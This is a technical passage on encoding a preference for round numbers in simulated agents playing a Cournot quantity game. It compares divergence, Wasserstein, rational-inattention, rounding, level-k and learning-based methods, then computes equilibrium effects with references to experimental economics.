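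Anyone who reproduces the method should check how the program calculates this penalty. Evans and Ganesh give an agent that takes action *a* a penalty of λ·π(*a*)·ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)). Summed over all actions, these terms equal λ times the divergence. But an agent takes each action with probability π(*a*), so the average penalty during training counts that probability twice. For a producer with a uniform prior and a spread of 3 units, the average is only about an eighth of the intended penalty. The λ in the program is therefore not interchangeable with the λ in the choice formula. A penalty of λ·ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) for each action gives the right average.

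Real people differ in how far they depart from their habits, so Evans and Ganesh draw each agent's λ from a normal distribution. They calibrate only the mean and standard deviation, instead of a separate λ for each of perhaps 100 agents. A normal distribution can produce negative values, which would reward an agent for leaving its prior, so they replace these with zero. At the largest standard deviation they try, which equals the mean, about one agent in six therefore has a λ of zero and maximises profit regardless of its prior.

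Evans and Ganesh train one policy for all agents with the same payoffs, because training a separate policy for every agent would be slow and each new value of λ would require more training. The policy's inputs include the agent's identity, λ, prior and observations of the market. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units uses these inputs to score each action, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the network is trained on many values of λ, it can also estimate how agents with intermediate values would behave.

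Proximal policy optimisation, the common algorithm used to train the policy, can itself use a Kullback-Leibler penalty. This penalty limits how much the policy changes between training steps and is unrelated to human habits. A designer who mistakes its weight for λ and adjusts it will change how the agents learn, not how strongly they prefer round numbers.

Training agents to maximise profit and adding their limitations afterwards, for instance by making their choices noisier, can leave them unprepared for imperfect opponents. Evans and Ganesh illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against a perfect opponent, an agent can do no better than play each option a third of the time. It should always play rock against someone who always plays scissors, but it will never have learned to do so if it trained only with perfect opponents.

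The same mistake can occur in the quantity game. In the three-producer market, agents that train only with profit-maximising rivals learn to make 15 units each. If two of the producers then follow a uniform prior over 8 to 32, they make 20 units each on average, and the third producer's best reply is (60 − 40)/2 = 10. That earns it 4 cents, compared with 3 if it still makes 15. The shortcut does no harm in the two-producer market if the rival's errors are symmetrical around 20, because the rival's average output, and therefore the best reply, stays the same.

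In a very different setting, Xu and colleagues found that an agent's limitations affect how it should treat others. They simulated flying robots that had to swap places without colliding, and gave one robot a different processing cost from the rest. That robot took a detour to avoid the others when its cost was higher, but flew almost straight while they moved aside when its cost was lower.

Evans and Ganesh warn that their training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in general, though it should approximate a quantal response equilibrium when all agents have the same λ and a uniform prior. In such an equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each player's choice probabilities respond to the others'. Designers can still test their program on a case with a known answer. In one such case, an agent with the corrected penalty, *w* = 4 and λ = 0.72 cents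 should learn to make 20 units about 27% of the time against a rival that always makes 16.

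## Other ways to encode the preference

Under the divergence penalty, an agent weighs its habit against profit every time it chooses. A designer could instead put the preference for round numbers in the cost of moving from one number to another, in a rounding step after the decision, in what agents expect of each other, or in where they start before they learn. Several of these methods can produce peaks at 20 and 25, but their results differ when profits rise, the market grows or players gain experience. The producer that expects its rival to make 16 units is a convenient test case because its best reply, 22, is not a round number.

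### Charging for distance

The Kullback-Leibler divergence ignores the order of the numbers. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose a penalty that grows with the distance an agent moves from its prior. Imagine the prior as piles of earth on the numbers 8 to 32. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work that will rearrange these piles into the agent's choice probabilities. If *T*(*i*, *j*) is the amount of probability that moves from *j* to *i*, then

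*W*(π, ρ) = smallest possible sum of *T*(*i*, *j*)·|*i* − *j*|ⁿ,

where the amounts leaving each *j* add up to ρ(*j*) and the amounts arriving at each *i* add up to π(*i*). The designer chooses *n*, usually 1 or 2. With *n* = 1, moving 10% of the probability from 20 to 22 takes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units of work.

Evans and colleagues have two further objections to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first is that it becomes infinite if an agent chooses something its prior gives zero probability, so a producer whose prior is to repeat its last output could never change its output. Giving every number a small probability, the usual remedy, made the penalty grow very quickly in the early rounds of a game. The second is that the divergence of π from ρ differs from that of ρ from π. This seems less serious, since the penalty for leaving a habit need not equal the penalty for returning to it.

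To illustrate their proposal, they reanalysed an experiment in which groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 40 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token returned only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing. Contributions drifted toward zero, but slowly, and most changes from one round to the next were smaller than five tokens. Increases and decreases were roughly balanced, so the drift toward zero cannot explain all the small changes.

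Contributions also peaked at prominent numbers such as 5 and 10. Evans and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they suggest building the bias into either the prior or the distances. They did not fit a round-number prior to the data, but compared how the penalties behave under three other priors: a uniform one, the player's own record up to the previous round, and certainty of giving nothing. The Wasserstein distance was finite for all three, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence was infinite for the last two. This makes the Wasserstein distance easier to use but is not evidence that it predicts people's choices better.

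The comparison also took each player's choice probabilities from their past contributions, so the probabilities change slowly whatever the player does. If a player gives nothing for nine rounds and then all 40 tokens in the tenth, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is only 4.

The simplest version of the rule cannot produce a gradual decline in this game. Every token a player keeps earns them 0.6 tokens. If changing the amount they give costs less than 0.6 per token, a player who considers one round at a time immediately stops giving. If it costs more, the player keeps giving the same amount. Squaring the distance (*n* = 2) solves this. If a change of *d* tokens costs 0.1·*d*², the player does best to give three tokens fewer each round. But neither version explains why people sometimes gave more than before.

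For the producer, suppose that λ is 0.25 cents per unit of distance. (This is not comparable with the 0.72 cents in the divergence rule, which does not depend on distance.) The producer can treat the prior probability at each number *j* separately, and does best to move it to the output *a* that maximises *U*(*a*) − λ·|*a* − *j*|, where *U*(*a*) is −0.04·(*a* − 22)² plus a constant. Moving from four units away from the best reply, 22, to three units away gains 0.04·(16 − 9) = 0.28 cents, which is more than the 0.25 cents it costs. The next step would gain only 0.20 cents, so the producer stops three units from 22.

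Probability at 10 and 15 therefore moves up to 19, probability at 30 moves down to 25, and probability at 20 and 25 stays where it is. The table compares the result with the divergence rule at λ = 0.72 cents.

| Output | Divergence rule, *w* = 4 | Distance rule, *w* = 4 | Distance rule, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 45% | 48% |
| 20 | 27% | 10% | 4% |
| 22 | 8% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 25 | 20% | 35% | 32% |

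The largest peak is at 19, which is not a prominent number, and it appears even with a uniform prior. The peak at 25 also has little to do with roundness, so a designer who looked only at 25 could mistake a side effect of the penalty for a preference. Squaring the distances moves the peaks off round numbers. If a move of *d* units costs 0.04·*d*² cents, all the prior probability moves halfway to 22, so the peaks at 10, 20 and 30 shift to 16, 21 and 26.

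Changing the distances, as the footnote suggests, works better. Halving the distance of every move that ends on a multiple of 5 shifts the peak at 19 to 20 and leaves the one at 25 in place. The new values are no longer true distances, because the value from 19 to 20 is smaller than the value from 20 to 19, but a program can still use them.

The distance rule suits agents who adjust a previous choice in small steps, such as a firm that starts from last month's output. It represents round numbers poorly unless the designer also changes the distances.

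### Letting the agent choose its prior

Under rational inattention, agents decide how much to learn about their payoffs, and the penalty is λ times the mutual information between situations and actions. Mutual information is the average, over the situations the agent might face, of the divergence of its choice probabilities from *p*(*a*), its overall frequency of choosing action *a*. So *p*(*a*) takes the place of ρ(*a*), but the designer cannot set it.

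This makes the calculation circular, because the agent's choices depend on *p*(*a*), which is an average of those choices. A program can guess *p*(*a*), work out the choices, average them to get a new *p*(*a*) and repeat until the values settle. Evans and colleagues set the method aside because researchers generally have to approximate *p*(*a*), which is even harder in a simulation where agents are also learning.

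Rational inattention can produce sharp peaks in the distribution of choices without any preference for particular numbers. Suppose a producer's rival is equally likely to make 12 or 28 units, so the best reply is 24 or 16 units respectively. When the unit cost of information, λ, is 0.72 cents, the producer does best to choose only between those two outputs, and picks the right one about 97% of the time. When λ is 2 cents, finding out what the rival is doing costs more than it is worth, so the producer always makes 20 units.

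The producer who does not investigate makes 20 because it is the best reply to the rival's average output, not because 20 is round. If the market grew from *K* = 60 to 72, that output would rise to 26, and the peaks at 16 and 24 would move to 22 and 30. Rational inattention is therefore a good choice when agents know how often different conditions occur and the observed peaks move with those conditions. It cannot explain peaks that stay at 15, 20 and 25 in markets where those outputs have no special value.

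### Deciding first and rounding afterwards

In a rounding mixture, a producer first settles on a desired quantity without regard to roundness, and then either keeps it or rounds it. Guo and Stewart's model of share purchases also begins with a desired quantity, but there each prominent number exerts a pull that depends on its weight. Here the designer specifies only what share of people round to each step:

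probability of choosing *z* = sum over steps *g* of (share who round to *g*) × (probability that the desired quantity rounds to *z*).

As in the earlier example, 30% of producers round to the nearest 5 and 20% to the nearest 10. If desired quantities have a spread of 3 units around 22, producers make 20 units about 36% of the time, 25 about 16% and 22 about 7%. The divergence rule gives similar figures of 27%, 20% and 8%.

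The two methods give opposite predictions if every profit becomes ten times larger while λ and the shares of rounders stay the same. Under the divergence rule, profit then matters more relative to habit, and the share of producers choosing 20 falls from 27% to 16%. In the mixture, higher profits only make people calculate more carefully before they round. Their desired quantities move closer to 22, which rounders mostly round to 20, so the share choosing 20 rises from 36% to 44%. A designer could let the number of rounders fall as the stakes rise, but would need data to set the rate.

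Statisticians have developed several refinements for modelling survey answers. In *Coarsened data in small area estimation*, the chance of rounding to 1, 5 or 10 depends on the logarithm of the number of cigarettes a person actually smokes, so heavy and light smokers can round differently. In the paper's simulated surveys, methods that ignored the rounding gave biased estimates and margins of error that were often wrong. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) also allows answers to cluster near a round number without landing on it. This could represent a producer who thinks of 20 and then makes 19 or 21.

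There is good evidence that some people habitually round more than others. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied a long-running American survey that asks people aged 50 and over for the percent chance of various events. Between 2002 and 2014, each person's way of rounding was fairly stable across surveys, although it varied somewhat by question topic. People with more education and better cognitive scores rounded less. This supports giving each simulated agent a lasting tendency to round, instead of drawing a new one for every decision.

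The survey also suggests that one rounding step may not fit everywhere. About half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. People also used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. The ends of a percentage scale mean impossible and certain, which gives people a reason to distinguish 1% from 5%. Producers near 8 or 32 units may not have a similar reason. Respondents over 80 and those in their fifties rounded more than those in between, whereas the oldest investors used whole-dollar prices least, so age may affect reports and trades differently.

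Giustinelli and colleagues work out how coarsely each person tends to round, then replace each rounded answer with an interval instead of trying to recover an exact belief. If someone who uses only multiples of 10 answers 20, their exact belief could be anywhere from 15 to 25. A designer can test a simulation the same way, by checking whether its unrounded output falls within the interval.

A rounding mixture is the natural choice when people work out an answer and then round it, or when they round only what they report. It is less convincing when people start at a round number such as 20 without first calculating an exact answer such as 22.

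### Replying to people who favour round numbers

Agents may also respond to a preference they expect in others. In a level-*k* model, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players do not think about anyone else, level-1 players make the best reply to level 0, level-2 players make the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most versions have level-0 players choose every option with equal probability, but a model could instead have them favour options that stand out.

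In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) used such a model to explain a puzzle in experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and colleagues. A hider put a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker opened one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time. Yet 40% of hiders and 45% of seekers chose the third box, which gave seekers a 32% chance of finding the prize.

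Crawford and Iriberri suppose that level-0 players favour the box marked B and the two end boxes. A level-1 hider expects the seeker to look in those boxes, so hides the prize in the third box. A level-2 seeker anticipates this and looks there. With enough players at levels 2 and 3, seekers choose the third box even more often than hiders do. When the boxes were numbered 1 to 4, the pattern was similar: 36% of hiders and 48% of seekers chose 3. A number can therefore be popular because of how people reason about each other, even if it is neither round nor well liked.

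The explanation depends on the third box being the least salient. Wolff tested this assumption with four experiments in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*. When 405 people simply had to click on one of the boxes, 38% chose B, 35% the third box, 21% the first and 6% the last. B also came first in people's guesses about what others would click on. When these measurements replaced the assumed pattern, the level-*k* model predicted hide-and-seek choices either barely better or worse than equal probabilities did, depending on the measure.

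Wolff made the model work for hide-and-seek by assuming that players who are indifferent between several boxes choose the more salient ones. The revised model failed in a discoordination game, where players win by choosing different boxes. It predicted that B would be the most common choice, at 44%, but only 26% of people chose B and 40% chose the third box. Giving each person their own measure of salience did not solve the problem.

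Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden also argued that no single pattern of salience could explain behaviour across games of matching, mismatching and hide-and-seek. Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that even naive players can tell these games apart, and that people trying to match often ask which rule would work best if everyone followed it. This is a fair defence for matching games, but it does not help much with Wolff's discoordination game, for which Wolff had measured salience separately.

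In the quantity game, a salience-based level 0 has little effect. Suppose that level-0 producers follow the prior with *w* = 4. Their average output is 20, and only the average matters for the best reply, so level-1 producers make exactly 20, as do all higher levels. Peaks at 15 and 25 appear only if some of the real producers are at level 0, in which case the action prior causes them.

The result changes if each producer expects the rival to make one particular round number. A producer who expects 10 does best by making (60 − 10)/2 = 25, one who expects 20 does best by making 20, and one who expects 30 does best by making 15. Those are the three peaks in the two-producer market, yet none of these producers prefers a round output. This explanation only works if most producers expect multiples of 10, because a producer who expects 15 would make 22 or 23. If *K* rose to 72, the peaks would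 move to 21, 26 and 31.

Level-*k* reasoning and imperfect choice can be combined. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared five kinds of model on ten sets of experimental data. Models in which players reason to a limited depth and tend to avoid mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff best predicted choices the models had not been fitted to. Their λ measures precision, so it is the reciprocal of the processing cost. These models used a uniform level 0, which a designer could replace with a round-number prior.

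GameNet, an earlier neural network described in *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025), learns level-0 behaviour from human games without any such assumption, using tables of payoffs. If someone reorders the actions in the table, GameNet's predictions change order in the same way. This makes learning more efficient, but the network cannot learn a preference for the label "20", as opposed to the payoffs in that row. A network meant to learn round-number preference needs the numbers themselves as an input.

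Level-*k* models are most useful when people play a game for the first time and their expectations about others matter. For the producers, measured expectations would be a better starting point than an assumed level 0.

### Starting values that fade

In a learning model, each action has a score that changes with experience, and agents choose high-scoring actions more often. The designer can give prominent numbers higher starting scores and let the agents learn from there.

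Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its accumulated payoff. Suppose that multiples of 5 start with a score of ln 4 and all other numbers with zero, and that each round adds the action's profit divided by 0.72 cents. If the rival always makes 16, the odds of 20 against 22 after *t* rounds are

4·exp(−0.16·*t*/0.72).

The odds fall from 4 at the start to 3.2 after one round, 0.43 after ten and 0.05 after twenty. Ten rounds of experience lower them as much as multiplying profits by ten does under the divergence rule.

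A small change to Hedge keeps the prior's influence from fading. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces piKL-Hedge, which increases the weight on the prior in step with the accumulated payoffs. Over many rounds, the choice probabilities approach those of the divergence rule, so the odds in this example settle at about 3.2 instead of falling to zero.

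How quickly starting values fade also depends on what agents learn from. Hedge updates the score of every action, including those the agent did not choose. An agent that learns only from its own choices may keep making 20, earn a reasonable profit and never discover that 22 pays slightly more. An early preference can then last indefinitely, even without a rule in the program to preserve it.

Encoding the preference as starting values makes sense if clustering declines over repeated rounds and returns when people meet an unfamiliar task. As with time pressure, testing this requires a task whose best reply is not a round number. Experience may not always remove the habit. Experienced eBay sellers still favour round asking prices, although some may be using them as a signal.

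### Learning the prior from people

A designer with enough data can train a program to imitate people and use it as the prior, without having to choose the prominent numbers.

Jacob and colleagues did this in several games. In chess, a network trained on millions of games predicted 53.2% of moves by strong amateurs rated around 1900. Adding a search that looked ahead but stayed close to the network's suggestions raised this to 54.3%. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, piKL-Hedge predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against the imitators. With a weaker penalty, it played better and predicted people more accurately than search without a prior.

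These results suggest that payoffs and human habits both help predict people's choices. Good players look ahead, which pure imitation captures poorly, while programs that only maximise their score play unlike people. But chess moves have no equivalent of a round number, so the results support the general method and not round-number preference in particular.

More recent work suggests that the prior may not need much data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers on roads shared with copies of themselves. The training rewarded drivers for reaching their destination safely and penalised them for departing from a prior learned from recorded human driving. The researchers then tested the drivers among vehicles replaying the movements of real traffic.

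| Human driving data | Collisions the simulated driver caused | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Half an hour of data gave most of the benefit, but ten minutes made collisions more frequent overall. The replayed vehicles could not react to the simulated driver, so the test shows only part of what would happen among real people. Cornelisse and colleagues also penalise the divergence of the prior from the agent's policy. Ortega and Braun penalise the reverse, so the choice formula derived from their penalty does not apply to these simulated drivers. Jacob and colleagues used both directions in different games and did not find the exact form critical.

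In the quantity game, a learned prior can count profit twice. If the program imitates producers who were already trying to make money, the prior includes their response to profit as well as their habits, and the agent then adds profit again. Suppose people follow the divergence rule exactly, with odds of 3.2 to 1 for 20 against 22. An agent that uses their choices as its prior and applies the same λ will have odds of 3.2·exp(−0.16/0.72), or about 2.6, and will look more careful than the people it imitates. The prior would also include any attempts to cooperate at 15, as would weights fitted to the producers' own choices.

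Researchers can estimate the prior and the processing cost together from people's behaviour. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) provide a general framework for this inference that can also include mistaken beliefs. They stress that researchers can learn nothing useful from behaviour alone unless they assume something about how people decide. A designer could assume that the producers know the profit formula and that only multiples of 5 have extra weight, and then estimate *w* and λ from the producers' choices against several different rivals.

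Learned priors are most useful when there are too many options to list or the options are too complex, as in driving or Diplomacy, and when the simulation will run under conditions similar to those in the data. With 25 outputs and a specific hypothesis about round numbers, a prior with one or two weights is easier to interpret and test than a learned one.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Where the clustering comes from | Distinctive prediction | When to use it |
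|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | The cost of moving away from a usual choice | Choices stop partway to the best reply, often at numbers that are not round | Agents adjust a previous choice in small steps |
| Rational inattention | Limited attention to changing conditions | Peaks move when the most profitable actions change | Agents know how often different conditions occur |
| Rounding mixture | A rounding step after the decision | Higher stakes do not reduce rounding unless the shares of rounders change | People calculate first, or round only their reports |
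| Salience-based level-*k* | Expectations about what others will choose | Choices change when expectations about others change | People play for the first time and their expectations are known |
| Starting values | High initial scores for round numbers | Clustering fades as agents learn about all their options | Choices are repeated and early rounds differ from late ones |
| Prior learned from people | Whatever habits the data contain | Peaks in the data persist, whatever caused them | Human data are plentiful and conditions will stay similar |

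## Computing how the preference shifts equilibrium in a quantity game

The producer that makes 20 units instead of 22 has so far faced a rival that always makes 16. A real rival would adjust its output if habit drew the first producer toward 20, and that would change the first producer's own best reply. To calculate how the preference affects total output and the market price, a designer must find choices for both producers that are consistent with each other.

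The experimenters' market is poorly suited to detecting an effect because with *K* = 60 the Nash quantity is 20, which is already a prominent number. A market one-tenth larger, with *K* = 66, makes an effect easier to detect. The price is then 2.64 − 0.04 × total output, the Nash quantity for two producers is 66/3 = 22, and each earns 19.36 cents at that quantity.

### Producers who use only multiples of 5

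The crudest assumption is that producers consider only 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Each producer then chooses the multiple of 5 nearest to its best reply, (*K* − *R*)/2.

| Rival's output | Best reply, *K* = 60 | Nearest multiple of 5 | Best reply, *K* = 66 | Nearest multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 20 or 25 | 25.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 15 or 20 | 20.5 | 20 |
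| 30 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 20 |

A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. With *K* = 60 there are three: both producers choose 20, or one chooses 15 and the other 25, in either order. The unequal pairs depend on ties. At 15 and 25 the producers earn 12 and 20 cents, and either could switch to 20 without changing its own earnings. The pair 19 and 21 depends on a tie in the same way when producers can choose any whole number.

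The students' choices also peaked at 15 and 25, but this pair only weakly explains the peaks. Neither producer has a reason to stay there, and the pair is no longer an equilibrium if *K* rises to 61 or falls to 59.

With *K* = 66, the only pure equilibria are 20 with 25 and 25 with 20, and this time no ties are involved. In both, the two identical producers choose different quantities, and nothing in the model determines which of them produces more. Total output is 45 instead of 44, so the price is 0.84 cents instead of 0.88. The producer at 20 earns 16.8 cents and the one at 25 earns 21.0.

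If a program pairs producers at random, they have no way to agree on who makes 25. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, making 20 with probability 80% and 25 with probability 20%. The best reply to the resulting average of 21 is 22.5, which is midway between 20 and 25, so the two are equally good. Total output averages 42, and each producer earns an average of 20.0 cents, more than at the Nash quantity. Restricting choices to multiples of 5 can therefore raise total output by one unit or lower it by an average of two, depending on the equilibrium.

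A simple test finds the pure equilibria for any number of producers. Let *g* be the step between allowed outputs and *T* the total output. A producer is at its best allowed output if that output is within *g*/2 of (*K* − *R*)/2, so *K* − *R* − 2*a* must lie between −*g* and *g*. Since *R* + *a* = *T*, every producer's output must be within *g* of *K* − *T*. The lowest and highest allowed outputs need a separate check. For two producers with *K* = 66, *g* = 5 and a total of 45, *K* − *T* is 21, so outputs from 16 to 26 qualify, including 20 and 25. For three producers, a total of 50 allows outputs from 11 to 21, so two of them make 15 and one makes 20. Without the restriction, each would make 16.5.

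The test also shows how often identical producers must make different quantities in equilibrium. Both can make *x* only if the Nash quantity is within a third of a step of *x*. With steps of 5, both can make 20 if the Nash quantity is between 18⅓ and 21⅔, and both can make 25 if it is between 23⅓ and 26⅔. The gap between those ranges is a third of a step wide, and if the Nash quantity falls there, the two producers make different quantities in every equilibrium.

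A program that searches for these equilibria can go wrong if it updates both producers at once. Starting from 20 each with *K* = 66, both switch to 25, then both return to 20, and so on forever. Updating them one at a time avoids the cycle. The reason is that this game has a potential function, a single formula whose value rises whenever one producer raises its own profit:

*K*·(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − *a*₁·*a*₂.

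When one producer changes its quantity, its profit changes by 0.04 times the change in this formula. Every profitable move therefore raises the formula's value, and because there are only 25 pairs, such moves must eventually end at an equilibrium. With *K* = 66, the formula gives 1,440 at 20 each, 1,425 at 25 each and its highest value, 1,445, at 20 and 25. *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) uses the same property in a harder Cournot game, where firms also decide when to produce and how much to store. Maximising the potential finds one equilibrium but can miss others. With *K* = 60, it finds the equilibrium at 20 each, where the potential is 1,200, but misses the one at 15 and 25, where the potential is 1,175.

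### Solving for average output under a softer prior

People do sometimes choose 22, so a prior with a finite weight is more realistic than an outright ban. The calculation is also easier than it looks, because only the rival's average output, *m*, affects expected profit:

expected profit = 0.04·*a*·(66 − *a* − *m*) = 0.04·*b*² − 0.04·(*a* − *b*)², with *b* = (66 − *m*)/2.

Here *b* is the best reply to the average. The divergence rule then gives

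π(*a*) ∝ ρ(*a*)·exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/(2σ²)), with σ² = λ/0.08.

If both producers have the same prior and the same λ, they can have the same average output. The designer looks for a fixed point, a value of *m* such that when each producer expects *m*, the formula gives choices that average *m*.

One way to find it is to guess *m*, calculate *b* and the 25 probabilities, and use the resulting average quantity as the next guess. With *w* = 4 on multiples of 5, a spread of 3 units and a first guess of 20, the averages are about 23, 21.5 and 22.25, and they converge on 22. With three producers, the guesses can bounce back and forth indefinitely, because each extra unit in the guess lowers the next average by about one unit. Bisection is safer. The calculated average always falls as the guess rises, so the two can be equal at only one point, and the program can keep halving an interval that contains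 it.

| Prior | Spread σ | Average output | Most common output | Share at 20 | Share at 22 | Share at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 22.0 | 22 | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| Weight 4 on multiples of 5 | 3 | 22.0 | 20 | 27% | 8% | 20% |
| Weight 4 on multiples of 5 | 1 | 21.9 | 22 | 16% | 34% | 2% |
| Weight 4 on multiples of 10 only | 3 | 21.7 | 20 | 31% | 10% | 6% |
| Weight 8 on multiples of 10, 4 on other multiples of 5 | 3 | 21.8 | 20 | 41% | 7% | 17% |

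With a spread of 3 units, the prior on multiples of 5 makes 20 the most common output and more than doubles its share. Average output hardly changes, and neither does the standard deviation of choices, which is 3.0 with or without the prior. A designer could therefore leave this prior out when estimating only the average price, but would need it to estimate how often each price occurs. For example, a total of 45 units, which gives a price of 0.84 cents, comes up in 14% of rounds with the prior and 9% without it, mainly because 20 and 25 are both popular and add up to 45.

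When the preference does shift average output, the shift is only a fraction of a unit. With a spread of 1, average output is 21.86, and the graded weights, which treat 20 as rounder than 25, bring it to about 21.75. Sampling noise can easily hide shifts this small in a simulation. With weight only on multiples of 10, a program would need about 400 independent choices for the difference from 22 to reach twice its standard error, so it is better to calculate the averages directly where possible.

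Evans and Ganesh note that a quantal response equilibrium, in its usual form, assumes that everyone has the same processing cost and knows it. In the quantity game, a producer only has to predict its rival's average output correctly, without knowing whether or how strongly the rival prefers round numbers. With the prior on multiples of 5 and a spread of 3, even a producer who wrongly assumed that its rival had no such preference would predict the same average to within a hundredth of a unit.

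The designer should also start the two producers from different guesses, in case they settle at different averages. This can't happen with any of the priors in the table. But if the spread is 1 and *w* is so large that producers almost never choose ordinary numbers, one can end up nearly always making 20 while the other makes 25 about 92% of the time. A very strong prior can therefore produce the same unequal pairs as the market restricted to multiples of 5.

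### Why the average barely moves

Prominent numbers on either side of the best reply pull in opposite directions. The strength of each pull is the number's distance from the best reply multiplied by exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), the factor that makes choices with large payoff losses rare. With a best reply of 22 and a spread σ of 3, the number 20 is 2 units away and pulls down by 1.60, while 25 is 3 units away and pulls up by 1.82. Including the remaining multiples of 5 brings the totals to 2.07 downward and 2.05 upward, so the pulls nearly cancel.

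With a spread of 1, producers rarely choose a quantity as high as 25. The downward pull from 20 is 0.27 and the upward pull from 25 is 0.03, so the average falls. Giving extra weight only to multiples of 10 also lowers the average at a spread of 3, because the next prominent number above 22 is then 30. The pulls are 1.61 downward and 0.23 upward.

As a rule, the pulls almost cancel once the spread exceeds half the distance between equally weighted prominent numbers, or 2.5 for multiples of 5. With *w* = 4, the largest possible gap between a producer's average output and its best reply is about 0.44 units at a spread of 1, 0.16 at 2, 0.04 at 2.5 and less than 0.01 at 3. The rule does not cover graded weights, because the multiples of 10 that carry extra weight are 10 units apart and their pulls almost cancel only at a spread of about 5. It also fails near the ends of the range, where there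 are few or no prominent numbers on one side.

The ends of the quantity range can shift average output even without a round-number preference. With a uniform prior and a spread of 6, average output in this market is 21.7, the same as with extra weight on multiples of 10 and a spread of 3. The range runs from 8 to 32, so producers who make large errors can land further below 22 than above it. The designer should therefore measure the effect of a round-number prior against a uniform prior with the same spread, not against the Nash quantity.

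The range of allowed quantities matters more when the Nash quantity is far from the middle of that range. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, calculated quantal response equilibria for markets in which producers could choose any whole number from 0 to 50. With four producers, the Nash quantity was 16, but the average quantity in the quantal response equilibrium was 20.6. With two, the Nash quantity was 26.7, close to the middle of the range, and the average was 26.8. They argue that this could partly explain why people compete harder in markets with more producers. A uniform prior over an arbitrary range is also an assumption about behaviour, and in the four-producer market it moves output much further than any of the round-number priors in the table.

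### How rivals offset a habit

When a habit does pull producers to one side, their rivals' replies reduce its effect. Suppose that each of *n* producers makes δ units more than its best reply, where δ is negative if the habit pulls downward. The rivals' total output is (*n* − 1)·*m*, so

*m* = (*K* − (*n* − 1)·*m*)/2 + δ, which gives *m* = (*K* + 2δ)/(*n* + 1).

Without the habit, *m* would be *K*/(*n* + 1). The habit shifts average output by 2δ/(*n* + 1), which is two-thirds of δ with two producers, half with three and a fifth with nine. For example, with extra weight on multiples of 10 and a spread of 3, each producer's average is 0.43 units below its best reply, but only 0.28 units below the Nash quantity of 22. The second gap is smaller because each producer expects the other to make less than 22, which raises its own best reply to 22.14. δ has to be calculated at the fixed point, because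 the strength of the pull depends on where the best reply lies.

If only some producers have the habit, the change in total output is 2/(*n* + 1) times the sum of their individual pulls. For example, if one of two producers always makes one unit less than its best reply and the other always makes its best reply, total output falls by 0.67 units. The producer with the habit makes 1.33 units less, which exceeds its one-unit pull because its rival makes 0.67 units more. In a mixed population, the habit can therefore affect how output is divided among producers more than it affects total output.

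### Games in which a bias spreads

Economists call the producers' outputs strategic substitutes, which means that when one producer makes more, the others do best by making less. In games of strategic complements, players do best by moving in the same direction. Price competition often works this way, since a shop can usually charge more when its rivals do.

A shared bias moves the average further in a game of complements than in the quantity game. Suppose a player's best reply rises by half a unit for each unit that the others' average rises. A bias that shifts every player's reply by δ then shifts the average by δ/(1 − ½), or 2δ. In the two-producer quantity game, the best reply falls by half a unit instead, so the average shifts by δ/(1 + ½), or two-thirds of δ, which is a third as far.

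Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, studied economies that mix sophisticated people with naive ones who are worse at forming expectations. They found that under strategic complements naive people have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome. Sophisticated people have reason to go along with them, which adds to the bias instead of offsetting it.

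Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested this idea with students in Zurich. Groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30 over 30 periods, and each student's earnings depended on their own price and the average of the others'. In one version the best reply rose with that average, and in the other it fell equally steeply. Both versions had the same equilibrium and the same penalty for missing the best reply. After 15 periods the experimenters announced a change that cut the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5.

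In the next period, prices averaged 6.6 above the new equilibrium under complements and 1.17 below it under substitutes. Prices stayed significantly above it for eight periods under complements but never differed significantly from it under substitutes. Students in both versions mostly made the best reply to what they expected others to do, so the difference came from their expectations. Under complements, they expected others to stay near the old price.

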